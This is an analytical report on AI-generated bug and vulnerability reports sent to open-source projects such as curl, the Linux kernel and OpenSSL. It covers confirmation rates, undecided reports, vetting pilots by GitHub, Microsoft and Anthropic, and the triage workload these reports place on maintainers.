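| Reports | 396 | 2,508 | 96 | 117,918 |
| Valid | 25.5% | 32.5% | 22.9% | 29.2% |
| Invalid | 12.1% | 20.6% | 36.5% | 27.8% |
| Uncertain | 62.4% | 47.0% | 40.6% | 43.0% |
| Valid, among decided reports | 67.8% | 61.2% | 38.6% | 51.3% |

These raw percentages can mislead because projects treat reports differently and AI-involved reports went disproportionately to some projects. For example, almost half of the AI-involved reports went to Python projects, which received a quarter of all reports. The researchers therefore compared AI-involved reports with others that the same project received in the same three-month period.

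On this comparison, AI-involved reports overall were 1.58 percentage points less likely to be valid (95% confidence interval: 3.83 points lower to 1.17 points higher), so any real difference is probably small. Maintainers confirmed AI-discovered reports 10.92 points less often than comparable ones, and the confidence interval excludes zero (2.5 to 16.8 points lower). But they did not reject AI-discovered reports significantly more often. They left 62.37% of them without a verdict, 13.25 points more than for comparable reports, though that gap is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

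### What undecided reports do to a success rate

Suppose an AI company and ordinary users each send the image library's volunteers 40 bug reports.

| | AI company | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 10 | 12 |
| Rejected | 5 | 11 |
| No verdict | 25 | 17 |
| Confirmed, out of all reports | 25% | 30% |
| Confirmed, out of decided reports | 67% | 52% |

The company can truthfully advertise a 67% success rate and say that it beats the users, although the volunteers confirmed fewer of its reports than of theirs. These invented figures are close to the real ones in the study, where AI-discovered reports also look worse than others by one calculation and better by the other. The choice of calculation matters even for the 53 reports that Liu and colleagues submitted themselves. Maintainers had confirmed 70% of all 53 reports, but 95% of those that had received a verdict.

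Both calculations are flawed. Dividing by all reports counts the undecided ones as rejected, while dividing by decided reports assumes that the undecided ones are just as likely to be real bugs. The true share of real bugs among the AI-discovered reports could be anywhere from 26%, if none of the undecided ones is real, to 88%, if all of them are. For reports with no known AI involvement, the range is 29% to 72%. These ranges overlap too much to tell from the verdicts alone which group contained more real bugs.

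Among decided reports, AI-discovered ones have a raw lead of 16.5 points, but they are 3.73 points behind when compared with reports from the same project and quarter, with an interval from 13.3 points behind to 6.3 ahead. The raw lead came from differences in where and when people sent the reports. The comparison does not show what maintainers would have decided about reports they never judged.

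Undecided reports also complicate the study's most encouraging result. Among AI-involved reports with a verdict, the valid share rose by 4.89 percentage points a quarter, after adjusting for differences between projects and AI roles. But the undecided share also rose, from 43% in 2024 to 52% in the first nine months of 2026. If maintainers had stopped answering bad reports, the valid share would have risen without any improvement in the reports.

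A rough calculation suggests that this cannot explain the whole rise. If half of the decided reports in 2024 were valid, and every additional undecided report in 2026 was an invalid one that maintainers would once have rejected, the valid share would rise from 50% to 59%. A rise of 4.89 points a quarter is about 20 points a year, so the reports probably did get better, as maintainers at curl and the kernel also found. The calculation assumes that maintainers did not otherwise change which reports they left unanswered.

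curl's own confirmation rate largely avoids the problem because its team answers what it receives. For projects that leave many reports unanswered, a confirmation rate means little unless the number of undecided reports appears next to it.

### AI-made reproducers and diagnoses

Whether a report was valid depended more on what the reporter used AI for than on whether they used it. Among decided reports, those where the reporter had used AI to reproduce or test the bug had 2.25 times the odds of being valid. An increase of that size would raise a 50% chance to 69%. Using AI to diagnose the problem multiplied the odds by 1.42, and using it to write the report made no measurable difference.

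These are associations, and people who build a reproducer may be more careful in other ways. Some people presumably tried to reproduce a bug, failed, and never reported it. If so, their attempts still helped maintainers by sparing them bad reports.

AI-made reproducers were also less reliable than others. Maintainers rejected 23.53% of them, compared with 5.14% of the rest. However, the study found only 34 reproducers that somebody had explicitly identified as AI-made, of which maintainers rejected eight. Maintainers may have examined these more strictly because they knew AI had made them, or may have mentioned AI only because a script had failed. AI-reproduced bugs were still more likely to be valid, which is consistent with this result if some reporters ran the script before sending it and others did not.

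A valid report can also explain the bug incorrectly. Maintainers rejected or corrected about a third of the technical claims in valid reports and about a third of the proposed fixes. Maintainers who trust an explanation because the crash is real may therefore fix the wrong problem.

### Fewer replies, and two ways to read them

AI-discovered reports received less attention from maintainers than others, although the usual complaint about AI reports is that they take up maintainers' time. Liu and colleagues counted the actions maintainers took in their replies during the first 30 days, such as asking for information, running a test, investigating the code or suggesting a fix. Reports with no known AI involvement received 2.00 such actions on average. AI-discovered reports received 0.93 fewer than comparable ones, and AI-assisted reports received 0.46 more.

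On an optimistic reading, AI-discovered reports are easier to handle. They are the most complete group, with 56% rated high for completeness, compared with 34% of reports without known AI involvement. A maintainer who already has the version number and steps to reproduce the bug needs to ask fewer questions.

But requests for information and checks for duplicates account for only 0.15 of the 0.93 missing actions. The rest are 0.44 fewer actions to validate the bug and 0.34 fewer to resolve it, and a good report should lead to more of this work, not less. In the study as a whole, highly complete reports received more of both than poor ones. Neglect therefore explains the pattern better than easy handling does.

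Fewer than one in five AI-discovered reports got any reply from a maintainer in the first 30 days. Of the 160 that were closed within 90 days, 96 had no clear verdict and 71 had no follow-up comment. Liu and colleagues suggest that maintainers have little reason to investigate a possible bug when no user has encountered it and nobody is available to answer questions. A few of the 71 may have been fixed without comment, since GitHub can close an issue automatically when someone merges a change that refers to it.

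The low number of actions is also poor evidence that the reports are a light burden, because a maintainer can read a report, doubt it and move on without recording anything in the tracker. AI-discovered reports are also longer, with a median of about 2,850 characters compared with 1,640 for reports without known AI involvement. They may therefore take up some of maintainers' time even when they get no answer, while the bugs they describe stay unfixed.

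Neglect of machine-found bugs predates language models. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) compares bug-finding programmes by how their findings reach maintainers. From 2019 to 2023, kernel maintainers fixed 26% of the reports from syzbot, an automated fuzzing system, within 90 days. The figure was 71% for OSS-Fuzz, a Google fuzzing service that projects build into their own work.

| How findings arrive | Share fixed |
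|---|---|
| In bulk, to outside maintainers | 5–26% |
| As selected reports, to outside maintainers | 58–94% |
| Through OSS-Fuzz | 71% |

Anthropic's reports belong in the first row. By November 2026, maintainers had fixed 25% of those that an outside firm had reviewed and 5% of those that Anthropic had sent directly. The difference may not be due to review, because most of the reviewed findings were rated as serious, and maintainers may fix those sooner anyway. As Lbath and colleagues warn, the programmes also differ in their targets, the age of their reports and how many are valid, so the table cannot isolate the effect of how reports arrive.

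Companies that search their own code have done better. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that large US firms with early access to Anthropic's Mythos more than doubled their published vulnerabilities relative to Chinese and Russian firms without it, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

Some open-source maintainers also use AI to handle reports. Liu and colleagues found that the share of maintainer replies involving AI rose from 0.07% in 2024 to 3.40% in the first nine months of 2026. Bots wrote about two thirds of the replies involving AI over the whole study, and five projects accounted for 64% of such replies in 2026. So most maintainers in the sample were still answering reports without visible AI help.

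### What public trackers leave out

The reports that overwhelmed curl and the kernel's security team were mostly private, so a study of public trackers misses most of them. The AI-discovered bugs in public trackers may be ones that the finder considered harmless, or ones reported by someone who did not know the reporting rules. Maintainers might ignore these reports while responding promptly to private ones. The study therefore cannot show how maintainers treat AI-found vulnerabilities in particular.

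Much AI use also goes undetected. The study could recognise it only when a reporter disclosed it or a maintainer suspected it, and curl's experience suggests that people soon learn not to admit it. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) examined pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that maintainers had marked as slop, and found that only 13.9% disclosed AI use from the start. Disclosure is also rare in CVE records. Lbath and colleagues found that fewer than 3% of those published in each quarter of 2026 named an AI system as the finder.

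Undisclosed AI reports are counted as "no known AI", which lowers the count of AI reports and makes the two groups look more alike. If careless users are also less likely to disclose AI use, the disclosed reports will make AI look better than it is. The finding of no overall difference in validity therefore applies only to acknowledged and suspected AI use, and the effect of all AI use could be different.

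### Why reviewers reject reports

Many rejected reports describe something real. Liu and colleagues found that maintainers described the behaviour as intended in 25% of invalid AI-involved reports and as outside the project's scope in 23%, though a report could be rejected for more than one reason. Incorrect technical claims were 14 percentage points more common among rejected AI-discovered reports than among rejected reports without known AI involvement. This figure is rough because only about 48 AI-discovered reports were rejected.

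An AI security product sent a typical wrong claim to Browser-use, a tool that lets AI systems operate a web browser. The report listed ten findings that supposedly remained after several AI agents had filtered out false positives. One finding, labeled "Validated", was that an attacker who controlled the variable holding an address could make the program fetch data from a dangerous address. But the address was a constant written into the code, so an attacker could not change it.

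Someone using Claude sent OpenSSL a much simpler report. The code was supposed to stop if either of two required inputs was missing, but it stopped only if both were missing. The reporter admitted to not being an expert on the type of processor involved, explained the mismatch and left the judgement to the maintainers. A maintainer traced the mistake to code copied from another file and promised a fix and tests. Checking where one value came from would have refuted the more elaborate Browser-use report.

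Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, studied 9,942 published reports from HackerOne without separating those written by AI. Reviewers had accepted 86% of them, compared with about 15% at curl, probably largely because few organisations publish their bad reports as curl does. The collection is therefore useful for studying why reports are rejected, but not for estimating how often.

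The researchers classified why reports of one common type, claims that a system leaks information, were rejected. The rejected reports described version numbers that were already public, passwords used only for testing, problems in another company's service, and deliberate trade-offs between security and convenience. In most of these cases the reporter had seen something real but misjudged whether it mattered. AI-written reports to curl and the kernel often have the same weakness, which suggests that they were written without enough context.

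Giving a model that context helped it predict the reviewers' decisions. GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, wrongly accepted 72% of the invalid reports in the main test. On reports about leaked information, it recognised 29% of the invalid ones without the added context. Adding a list of the systems that each organisation wanted tested raised this only to 33%. Showing it similar past reports instead, with the reasons for any rejections, raised it to 86%.

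A project that publishes its rejections could therefore help both reporters and their AI tools. Using such a model to close reports automatically would still be risky, because it also rejected 11% of the valid reports. Stronger models may do better now, but they would have no close precedent to learn from when a report describes a new kind of flaw.

Who sends a report may also influence reviewers. Zheng and colleagues found 259 pairs of very similar HackerOne reports that had received different verdicts. The reporter with the higher reputation got the better result in 60% of the pairs and the worse one in 25%, and in the rest the two reputations were equal. This is suggestive, but similarly worded reports can differ in important ways. In one pair, two people reported that attackers could trick users of two different websites into clicking on hidden parts of a page. One site's owner accepted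 the report from the reporter with the higher reputation. The other site belonged to Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and reviewers there noted that a click could not change anything sensitive, so both verdicts could be right.

Maintainers were already struggling with exaggerated reports as well as worthless ones before the recent surge. In their 2024 survey, Ayala and colleagues asked people who had handled bounty reports to rate twelve difficulties. Overstated severity ranked fourth and low-quality or spam reports fifth, although maintainers had mentioned spam most often when the researchers first asked them to list difficulties. Duplicates ranked second to last, but by 2026 they were one of the kernel team's main complaints, so the old ranking is a poor guide to what bothers maintainers today.

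### Evidence from proposed code changes

Fixes reach a project as pull requests, and the people who review them often handle bug reports too. Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) analysed more than two million pull requests and issues from 294 popular projects in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*. They used the pattern of 2023 and 2024 to estimate what 2025 would have looked like without a surge in AI use, then compared the estimate with what happened.

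Projects received 6.8% more pull requests than expected, or about 520 extra a week across the sample. The share that maintainers merged was only 1% lower than expected overall, but 18% lower (about nine percentage points) for people who had contributed to a project just once.

The figures only partly support the idea that strangers were sending projects large amounts of AI-written code. One-time contributors sent about 25 of the 520 extra pull requests a week, and regular contributors sent nearly all the rest. The number of issues was 8% lower than expected. The researchers tested their method by pretending that the surge had begun in January 2024. This test produced no false effect for pull requests but did produce one for issues, so the result for issues is unreliable. The researchers also could not observe who had used AI, and anything else that changed in 2025 could have affected the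 results.

Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular repositories for rejected AI work by looking for pull requests marked as slop in their titles or labels. They found 1,786, almost all from 2025 and 2026, in just 76 repositories. This count is a minimum because it misses projects that use other words or close bad contributions without labelling them. Maintainers merged fewer than 1% of these pull requests and typically closed the rest within about six hours. The low merge rate is unsurprising, since maintainers had called these contributions slop.

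The monthly number peaked at 342 in May 2026 and was still 335 in July. So slop in pull requests continued for months after Stenberg saw it practically disappear from curl's vulnerability reports. The two trends are compatible because proposing a change to code is different from claiming a vulnerability, and because maintainers may have started using the word "slop" more often.

When maintainers explained their decision, they mentioned breaches of the project's AI policy, changes that made no sense, missing tests, and sometimes only that the work looked AI-generated. The most common response, in 439 cases, was to give no reason. Raskin and colleagues suggest that tired maintainers may have stopped explaining their decisions, but also consider that not replying may have been a deliberate policy. Two projects account for 339 of the 439 cases, so the missing explanations may reflect the habits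 of a few teams more than exhaustion across open source.

Maintainers seem to give security-related changes extra scrutiny. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,293 security-related pull requests among more than 33,000 written by AI coding agents. Maintainers merged these less often than the agents' other pull requests and took longer to review them. Rejection was more closely associated with complexity and long-winded text than with the security topic.

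*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi and Turzo, 2026) found only 675 security-related submissions in a collection of about the same size, quite possibly the same one. It also found that some of the changes introduced new weaknesses, including ones that let an attacker inject commands or reach files outside the intended folder. AI-written fixes therefore still need a reviewer who understands security.

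Definitions of slop vary as much as definitions of security work. In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) analysed 1,154 online posts from discussions in which developers used the phrase "AI slop". They found many complaints that people who save time with AI pass the work on to reviewers. Searching for that phrase mostly finds annoyed people, so the posts explain the complaint but don't show how common it is. In a later essay, *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, Baltes et al. (2026) apply the word even to the needless length of an accurate vulnerability report. Stenberg reserves it for reports that don't identify a real problem, so the amount of slop in the same inbox could be far lower by his definition.

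## Trials that check findings before sending them

Maintainers complain that AI-written reports are wrong about what counts as a vulnerability, are too long and leave the repair to them. Finders can address these problems before sending a report, and several have tried to do so and recorded how maintainers responded.

### From thousands of findings to 99 reports

*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 private reports for six open-source projects. "Thousands" means at least 2,000, so at most about 5% of the findings became reports.

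A Taiwanese news article, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), lists the steps:

1. A Microsoft model called MAI Cyber scanned the projects' code.
2. GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicates.
3. Seven researchers from Microsoft's FORGE Lab checked the findings by hand, confirmed that each problem existed and worked out a specific fix.
4. The projects received the surviving findings as private reports.

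The manual check took about two days per project on average. That is roughly one hour of work per report sent if one researcher did it alone, or nearly seven hours if all seven worked on it full time. Microsoft paid for this work, which the maintainers would otherwise have had to do.

The six projects were AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. By 15 November 2026, their maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws (56%), and 14 of those fixes were in a released version. These counts don't show how many reports the maintainers confirmed. Maintainers presumably fix only what they consider real, so at least 56% of the reports probably described a problem worth fixing. But some of the 55 may be ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities, and the other 44 may include rejected reports as well as difficult repairs still in progress.

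The result compares well with Anthropic's. By early November, maintainers had fixed 25% of Anthropic's reviewed reports and 5% of its unreviewed ones. But the pilot had advantages besides its filter. All six projects had received money from a GitHub fund for open-source security, so their maintainers knew the sender and had probably already thought about security. They also received an average of about 16 reports per project, with suggested fixes.

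The comments from ImageMagick's maintainers are useful evidence because they had decided to join curl's summer pause. One said reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour before work on a fix could start, and that reports with verified suggestions made this much more efficient. A Netty maintainer said finding vulnerabilities was no longer the bottleneck, since fixing them depends on maintainers' limited time. Microsoft announced a new version of its security model along with the results, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the praise.

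The FORGE Lab also used the system behind the pilot, codenamed MDASH, on the Linux kernel. Zhang (2026), in *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*, counts 38 merged fixes (64%) and 33 CVEs from the 59 reports. Eight working exploits are better evidence of serious flaws than the CVEs, which the kernel project assigns so freely. The exploits let someone with access to a machine gain full control of it.

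Kernel maintainers received reports from both syzbot and the FORGE Lab. In earlier years, they had fixed 26% of syzbot's automated reports within 90 days. The fix rate for the FORGE Lab's small number of researched reports was 38 percentage points higher. This gap is not the effect of checking alone, because the years differ and the lab may also have picked more serious flaws.

### Fifty-three reports under strict rules

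Liu and colleagues tested their own advice to reporters by submitting 53 reports of bugs that AI had found through fuzzing. They followed three rules, which they call reproducibility, verification and accountability.

For reproducibility, every report used the same template. It gave the tested version, the affected component, the smallest input that caused the failure, the commands for building and running the test, and the resulting stack trace (a list of the functions running when the program failed).

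To verify each finding, the submitter reran the reproducer on the project's latest code. Other team members then looked for mistakes in the harness, the small program that a fuzzer uses to feed input to a library. Suppose a harness for the image library closes a picture and then tries to read its width. The program crashes, but the harness is at fault, because the library's documentation forbids using a picture after closing it. An AI tool that wrote the harness could easily report the crash as a bug in the library. The reviewers checked whether each harness called the library's functions in a permitted order, met their documented conditions and handled memory correctly.

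For accountability, each report disclosed the use of AI and stated that a person had verified the finding. The submitter also had to answer the maintainers' questions and follow the bug until it was resolved.

Maintainers accepted 37 reports, rejected two and gave no verdict on 14. The success rate is 69.81% of all 53 reports, or 94.87% of the 39 decided ones. If maintainers accept all 14 open reports, the overall rate will rise to 96%. Neither of the rejected reports was made up. One described a weakness that the maintainers did not consider worth fixing, and the other described failures that occurred only with sanitizers, debugging tools that stop a program at memory errors that might not otherwise crash it.

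Liu and colleagues compare their 69.81% with the 25.51% of AI-discovered reports that maintainers confirmed in their large study, which probably makes the rules look more effective than they are. A fuzzer produces a crash that anyone can repeat, but only 4% of the AI-discovered reports in the study came from fuzzing. A fairer comparison is with all the decided reports in the study that came from fuzzing, 73% of which were valid. The 95% for the researchers' own reports is still clearly higher, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference (with 39 verdicts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 99%). But researchers who plan to publish their success rate have an unusually strong reason to be careful, so ordinary reporters using the same template might do worse.

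The figures also leave out the findings that the internal reviewers held back. Without a count of the bad reports they stopped, it is impossible to tell how much work the rules saved maintainers.

Valsorda doubts that outsiders can contribute much to triage unless the maintainers already trust them. In his view, a security inbox is now about as noisy as the raw output of a language model, and maintainers could run the model themselves. The GitHub pilot fits his view, because the projects had a relationship with the sender. The 53 reports suggest that evidence can partly replace trust, since a maintainer can run a small reproducer without knowing anything about its author. A maintainer still needs time to run it, and 14 reports had no verdict.

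### A service without a human check

Anthropic's OSS Scanner sends reports without the human check that slows the company's other disclosures, but restricts who receives them. According to Anthropic, language models improved from finding under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the beginning of 2025 to finding over 85% in 2026.

A project's core maintainers have to apply for the service. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the company looks for established projects that matter for infrastructure and users' security, and considers how many people depend on them and whether they process data from strangers. Brand-new projects usually don't qualify. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that maintainers can tell the scanner what to test, which inputs an attacker might control, how to rate severity and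 what kinds of patches they want. Reports from the first scan arrive together by email. Later scans look for newly introduced flaws and ones that earlier scans missed.

These reports have no 90-day disclosure deadline, though one may start if Anthropic later validates a finding through its usual process and tells the maintainers. Waiving the deadline is sensible because a volunteer who doubts an unchecked report can put it aside without worrying that the details will become public. Projects can also pause the reports or leave the service.

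The maintainers' guidance could be the most valuable part of the design, because it gives the model the project's own rules on what counts as a vulnerability. Writing these rules down takes time, but a maintainer has to do it only once instead of explaining the same exclusion in reply to every report.

Anthropic intends the service for projects that already keep up with verified reports of high and critical flaws. This leaves out the teams with the least time, who continue to receive reports through the standard process. Anthropic's claim that eligible projects face "little downside" in signing up is too optimistic. Stenberg had to turn the archive of curl's findings into separate GitHub issues using a script and "lots of manual fiddling", and he spread the work over several days to spare his team. The archive also held 23 findings that the scanner classed as ordinary bugs, which the team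 had not analysed when he wrote about the test. But he added that other people with similar tools would probably have reported the same problems one by one if curl had not joined.

OpenSSL's experience was better. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said in Pogorelec's article that Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were "as good and sometimes better than what we get from people". He found AI reports from about 18 months earlier "appalling". He most values a working exploit, because an engineer can verify the flaw right away.

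### How 99% and 11% can both be right

Before the launch, penetration testers, who are paid to attack systems to find weaknesses, assessed 97 findings from an early version of the scanner. They judged that 85 (88%) met Anthropic's criteria for coordinated disclosure. Another 11 were genuine but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was false. In total, 99% of the findings were genuine, but curl accepted only 11% of its batch as vulnerabilities.

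| | Pre-launch check | curl's batch |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Penetration testers | The project's maintainers |
| Projects | 48 | 1 |
| Severity, before the verdict | High and critical only | 44 low, 1 medium |
| Findings | 97 | 45 |
| Described a real problem | 96 (99%) | 41 (91%) |
| Met the judges' bar | 85 (88%) | 5 (11%) |

The two groups of judges nearly agreed on whether the scanner finds real problems, but they differed widely on whether those problems should be treated as vulnerabilities.

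Severity probably explains much of it. None of curl's 45 findings would have qualified for the pre-launch check, because the scanner rated them all low or medium. If a finding rated high really does let an attacker do serious harm, almost any project will call it a vulnerability. Low-severity findings are harder to classify as bugs or vulnerabilities, and curl had just raised its threshold for calling a flaw a vulnerability.

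The judges also differ in their knowledge and duties. If a file crashes the image library's code for a 1990s format, a penetration tester may well accept the finding, as the firms behind Anthropic's 94.2% figure would. The library's volunteers close the same report because they plan to delete that code.

The projects matter too. The 97 findings averaged about two per project, while curl received 45 at once. People and machines had already searched curl's code many times, so the bugs that remain are more likely to be obscure.

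These conditions all differ at once, so it's impossible to tell from the figures how much each one contributes. Having the 48 projects' own maintainers judge the same 97 findings would isolate the effect of who does the judging. Until then, the pre-launch check is good evidence that the scanner rarely reports a severe flaw that doesn't exist, although one false finding in 97 is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 6%. The check is a poor basis for predicting how many reports a project will accept, especially if most of them are minor.

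### How often maintainers use the attached patches

Many of OSS Scanner's reports to curl came with a suggested patch. Stenberg writes that a few of these patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through the overlong report and write the fix.

In other projects, Liu and colleagues found 83 proposed fixes that the reporter or someone else had explicitly described as AI-made, and recorded how maintainers responded.

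| Maintainers' response | AI-made fixes | Other fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Used the fix | 17% | 21% |
| Asked for more information or work | 13% | 17% |
| Rejected or corrected it | 54% | 50% |

Maintainers used 14 of the 83 AI-made fixes and rejected or corrected 45. A fix counted as used was not necessarily merged unchanged, so the share merged as sent may be lower. Maintainers also used only a fifth of the other fixes, so a low rate is not unique to AI. When Liu and colleagues compared fixes from the same quarter, the odds that maintainers used an AI-made fix were about half the odds for other fixes. This difference is barely statistically significant, and with only 14 AI-made fixes used, a few more or fewer would change the result.

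Most of these fixes were suggestions in public bug reports, often from people who couldn't test them. Patches from specialists, such as Aisle's for OpenSSL, have done better. The GitHub pilot also had researchers work out the fixes. Patches that someone competent has tested seem to be better than those a chatbot adds at the end of a report, although no study has compared the two on the same bugs.

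A fix can stop the reported attack and still be wrong. The picture that breaks the image library is 65,536 pixels wide and 65,537 high. If an AI-written patch rejected every picture wider than 65,535 pixels, the reproducer would fail and the patch would appear to work. But a picture 65,535 pixels wide and 65,538 high would still overflow the 32-bit number, and the library would now refuse a harmless panorama 100,000 pixels wide and 1,000 high. The maintainers would want a patch that checks the product of width and height, and they have to understand the flaw to see why the first patch is wrong.

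How much a good patch helps depends on what takes a project's time. In his slides from October 2026, Stenberg complains that AI reports rarely contain fixes. But curl's team spends more time assessing reports than fixing bugs, so a reproducer and a short, accurate explanation save it more work than a patch does. A tested patch would help the Netty maintainer much more, since that maintainer sees fixing as the hard part.

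The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, scored finding and patching together. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) says that Team Atlanta won the $29.5 million contest with an autonomous system that found and patched real bugs in complex open-source projects. This is evidence that a machine can do both without human help, but not that the projects accepted the patches. Contest judges can check whether a patch stops the reproducer and passes the tests, which even the flawed panorama patch might do, but only maintainers can decide whether to accept it. Any accepted patches would appear in the projects' change histories.

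Several members of Team Atlanta later joined the Microsoft team that built MDASH. In the GitHub pilot, people still checked every finding and worked out the fix before a maintainer saw it. Evidently Microsoft did not think the system was reliable enough, or welcome enough, to contact volunteer maintainers on its own.

### What a fair comparison would need

None of these trials randomly selected which reports to check before sending or which projects would receive checked reports. The people running each trial chose the recipients, the findings or both, so a high success rate may reflect effective checking, easy bugs or well-organised maintainers.

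A randomized trial would also have to track the findings that the filter removes. Suppose a company has 400 findings and randomly picks 200 for review. Reviewers check those and send the best 40, and the company sends the other 200 unchecked. Suppose also that maintainers need 45 minutes to read each report, which is in the middle of the range the ImageMagick maintainer gave.

| | Checked | Unchecked |
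|---|---|---|
| Findings assigned | 200 | 200 |
| Reports sent | 40 | 200 |
| Vulnerabilities fixed | 24 | 30 |
| Fixes per report sent | 60% | 15% |
| Maintainers' reading time | 30 hours | 150 hours |

In this invented example, the checked reports have four times the fix rate, but the unchecked ones lead to six more fixes, because the reviewers discarded some real vulnerabilities. Maintainers spent 120 more hours reading the unchecked reports, or 20 hours for each extra fix. A trial would need to measure both the fixes lost by checking and the reading time saved. The GitHub pilot cannot be used to estimate either, because nobody sent the thousands of discarded findings to the projects.

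Assigning whole projects to the checked or unchecked group would be better than assigning single reports. A maintainer who receives ten unchecked reports, eight of them worthless, may read the eleventh less carefully even if a person has checked it. The trial would then underestimate the benefit of checking.

Anthropic is in a good position to run such a trial because its backlog of unreviewed candidates already means some projects must wait for checked reports. Among projects willing to accept checked or unchecked reports, it could randomly choose which ones its reviewers serve first. It could still send critical findings to reviewers immediately.

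## What reports cost the people who receive them

Maintainers rarely time their work on vulnerability reports, so the best figures are estimates from people who have handled many of them. In July 2025, Stenberg wrote that each report to curl occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report. Eight reports had arrived in the previous week, so the team may have spent 12 to 96 person-hours on them. Stenberg works on curl full time and had time for his share, but he pointed out that his colleagues might have only three hours a week for the project, and one bad report could use up all three.

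Other estimates cover different parts of the work. The ImageMagick maintainer in GitHub's pilot estimated 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a report before starting a fix. By October 2026, Stenberg estimated hours to days per issue and noted that better reports take longer. The calculations below assume three hours per report, near the low end of curl's range.

Producing a finding costs far less than checking it. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security, which sells tools for protecting applications. An AI scan of a company's 1.8-million-line program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes of an engineer's time per finding, checking them cost $128,000. Each finding cost about nine cents to produce and $36 to check. The 30 minutes looks like an assumption, and Contrast may benefit if raw AI output seems expensive. But even at three minutes per finding,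 checking would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

### Hours per confirmed vulnerability

Dividing the hours per report by the confirmation rate gives the work behind each confirmed vulnerability:

hours per confirmed vulnerability = hours per report ÷ confirmation rate

If each report takes three hours, a team spends 18 hours per vulnerability when one report in six describes a real one, and 75 hours when only one in 25 does. These rates are close to Stenberg's estimates for curl before low-quality AI reports began arriving and when they were at their worst.

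The same formula shows why curl's maintainers did not feel relieved when the reports improved.

| Period at curl | Reports per week | Confirmation rate | Assumed hours per report | Hours per vulnerability | Hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 2 | 5% | 3 | 60 | 6 |
| April 2026 | 8.4 | 15% | 3 | 20 | 25 |
| April 2026, if better reports take twice as long | 8.4 | 15% | 6 | 40 | 50 |

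On these assumptions, the work per vulnerability fell by a third to two thirds, while the weekly workload grew at least fourfold. This is progress if the goal is to find flaws with less work, but not for a volunteer with three free hours a week.

The formula counts all the time spent on reports as time spent on vulnerabilities, although many other reports lead to useful fixes. If every real bug counts as a success, a little under 60% of curl's reports in 2026 were worthwhile, and the time spent per worthwhile report was about five hours.

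### When reports arrive faster than people can judge them

Suppose the image library's three volunteers have a total of 24 hours a week for reports. If each report takes three hours to judge, they can get through eight a week. If ten arrive every week, the backlog grows by two a week and reaches 104 after a year. It stops growing only if fewer reports arrive, each one takes less time, or the volunteers find more hours. Handling the reports in a better order would not slow its growth.

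Backlogs form even before the average number of incoming reports reaches the team's limit, because reports come in bursts and some take much longer than others. The next table uses the simplest textbook model of a queue, in which arrivals and handling times vary at random. It assumes the team can judge eight reports a week on average.

| Reports arriving per week | Average number waiting or in progress | Average time from arrival to verdict |
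|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | under 2 days |
| 6 | 3 | 3.5 days |
| 7 | 7 | 1 week |
| 7.8 | 39 | 5 weeks |
| 8 or more | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Going from 4 reports a week to 6 adds less than two days to the average wait, while going from 7 to 7.8 adds four weeks. A modest increase can therefore put a team that was coping well far behind within months, and actual increases have been larger. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) notes that the bounty platform Bugcrowd reported a 334% rise in its queue volume within three weeks. After a rise of that size, even a team that had been using only a quarter of its capacity would fall behind.

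A long queue also creates work, because the flaw stays in the code while a report waits, and other people's tools can find it and produce duplicate reports. Stenberg's account of the pressure on curl also describes the mental strain of having a list of possible security problems that nobody has under control.

A real backlog doesn't grow forever, because people eventually stop answering, reject reports after a quick glance, or close the inbox, as curl did in July. By November, 29% of Anthropic's reports were unanswered, and some of those may have gone to projects that had reached this point.

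### Why a plausible mistake costs more than an absurd one

If the image library's volunteers receive a report about an overflow in a function that the library does not contain, they can rule it out in minutes with a text search. Another report might correctly state that the function for reading colour tables does not check the table's length, and conclude that an attacker can write past the table's end.

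One volunteer thinks that the rest of the code always checks the length before calling this function. To reject the report, the volunteer has to find every call, confirm that the check comes before each one, and consider whether an outside program could call the function directly. This takes at least as much work as confirming a real vulnerability, because a single crash can prove that a flaw exists, but repeated failures to cause a crash don't rule out a flaw.

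The confirmation rate does not reflect this difference. Suppose a team receives 25 reports and only one describes a vulnerability, a confirmation rate of 4%. That report takes three hours to judge. If the other 24 are absurd and take ten minutes each, the team spends seven hours in all. If they are plausible and take three hours each, it spends 75 hours.

Plausible reports are also more likely to need a second opinion, and misjudging one does more damage. If the volunteers accept the report about the colour table, they may publish a needless security warning or merge a patch that breaks something. As AI systems stop citing functions that don't exist, more of the remaining mistakes are ones that only someone who knows the project can catch.

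### Costs beyond the time spent on false reports

curl's maintainers now lose more time to true reports of trivial flaws than to false reports. For each vulnerability they accept, they write a patch, find out which version introduced the flaw, and write a detailed advisory. Stenberg argues that when a flaw needs a combination of options that nobody is likely to use, publishing a CVE for it protects no users and makes work for curl and everyone who has to respond to the CVE.

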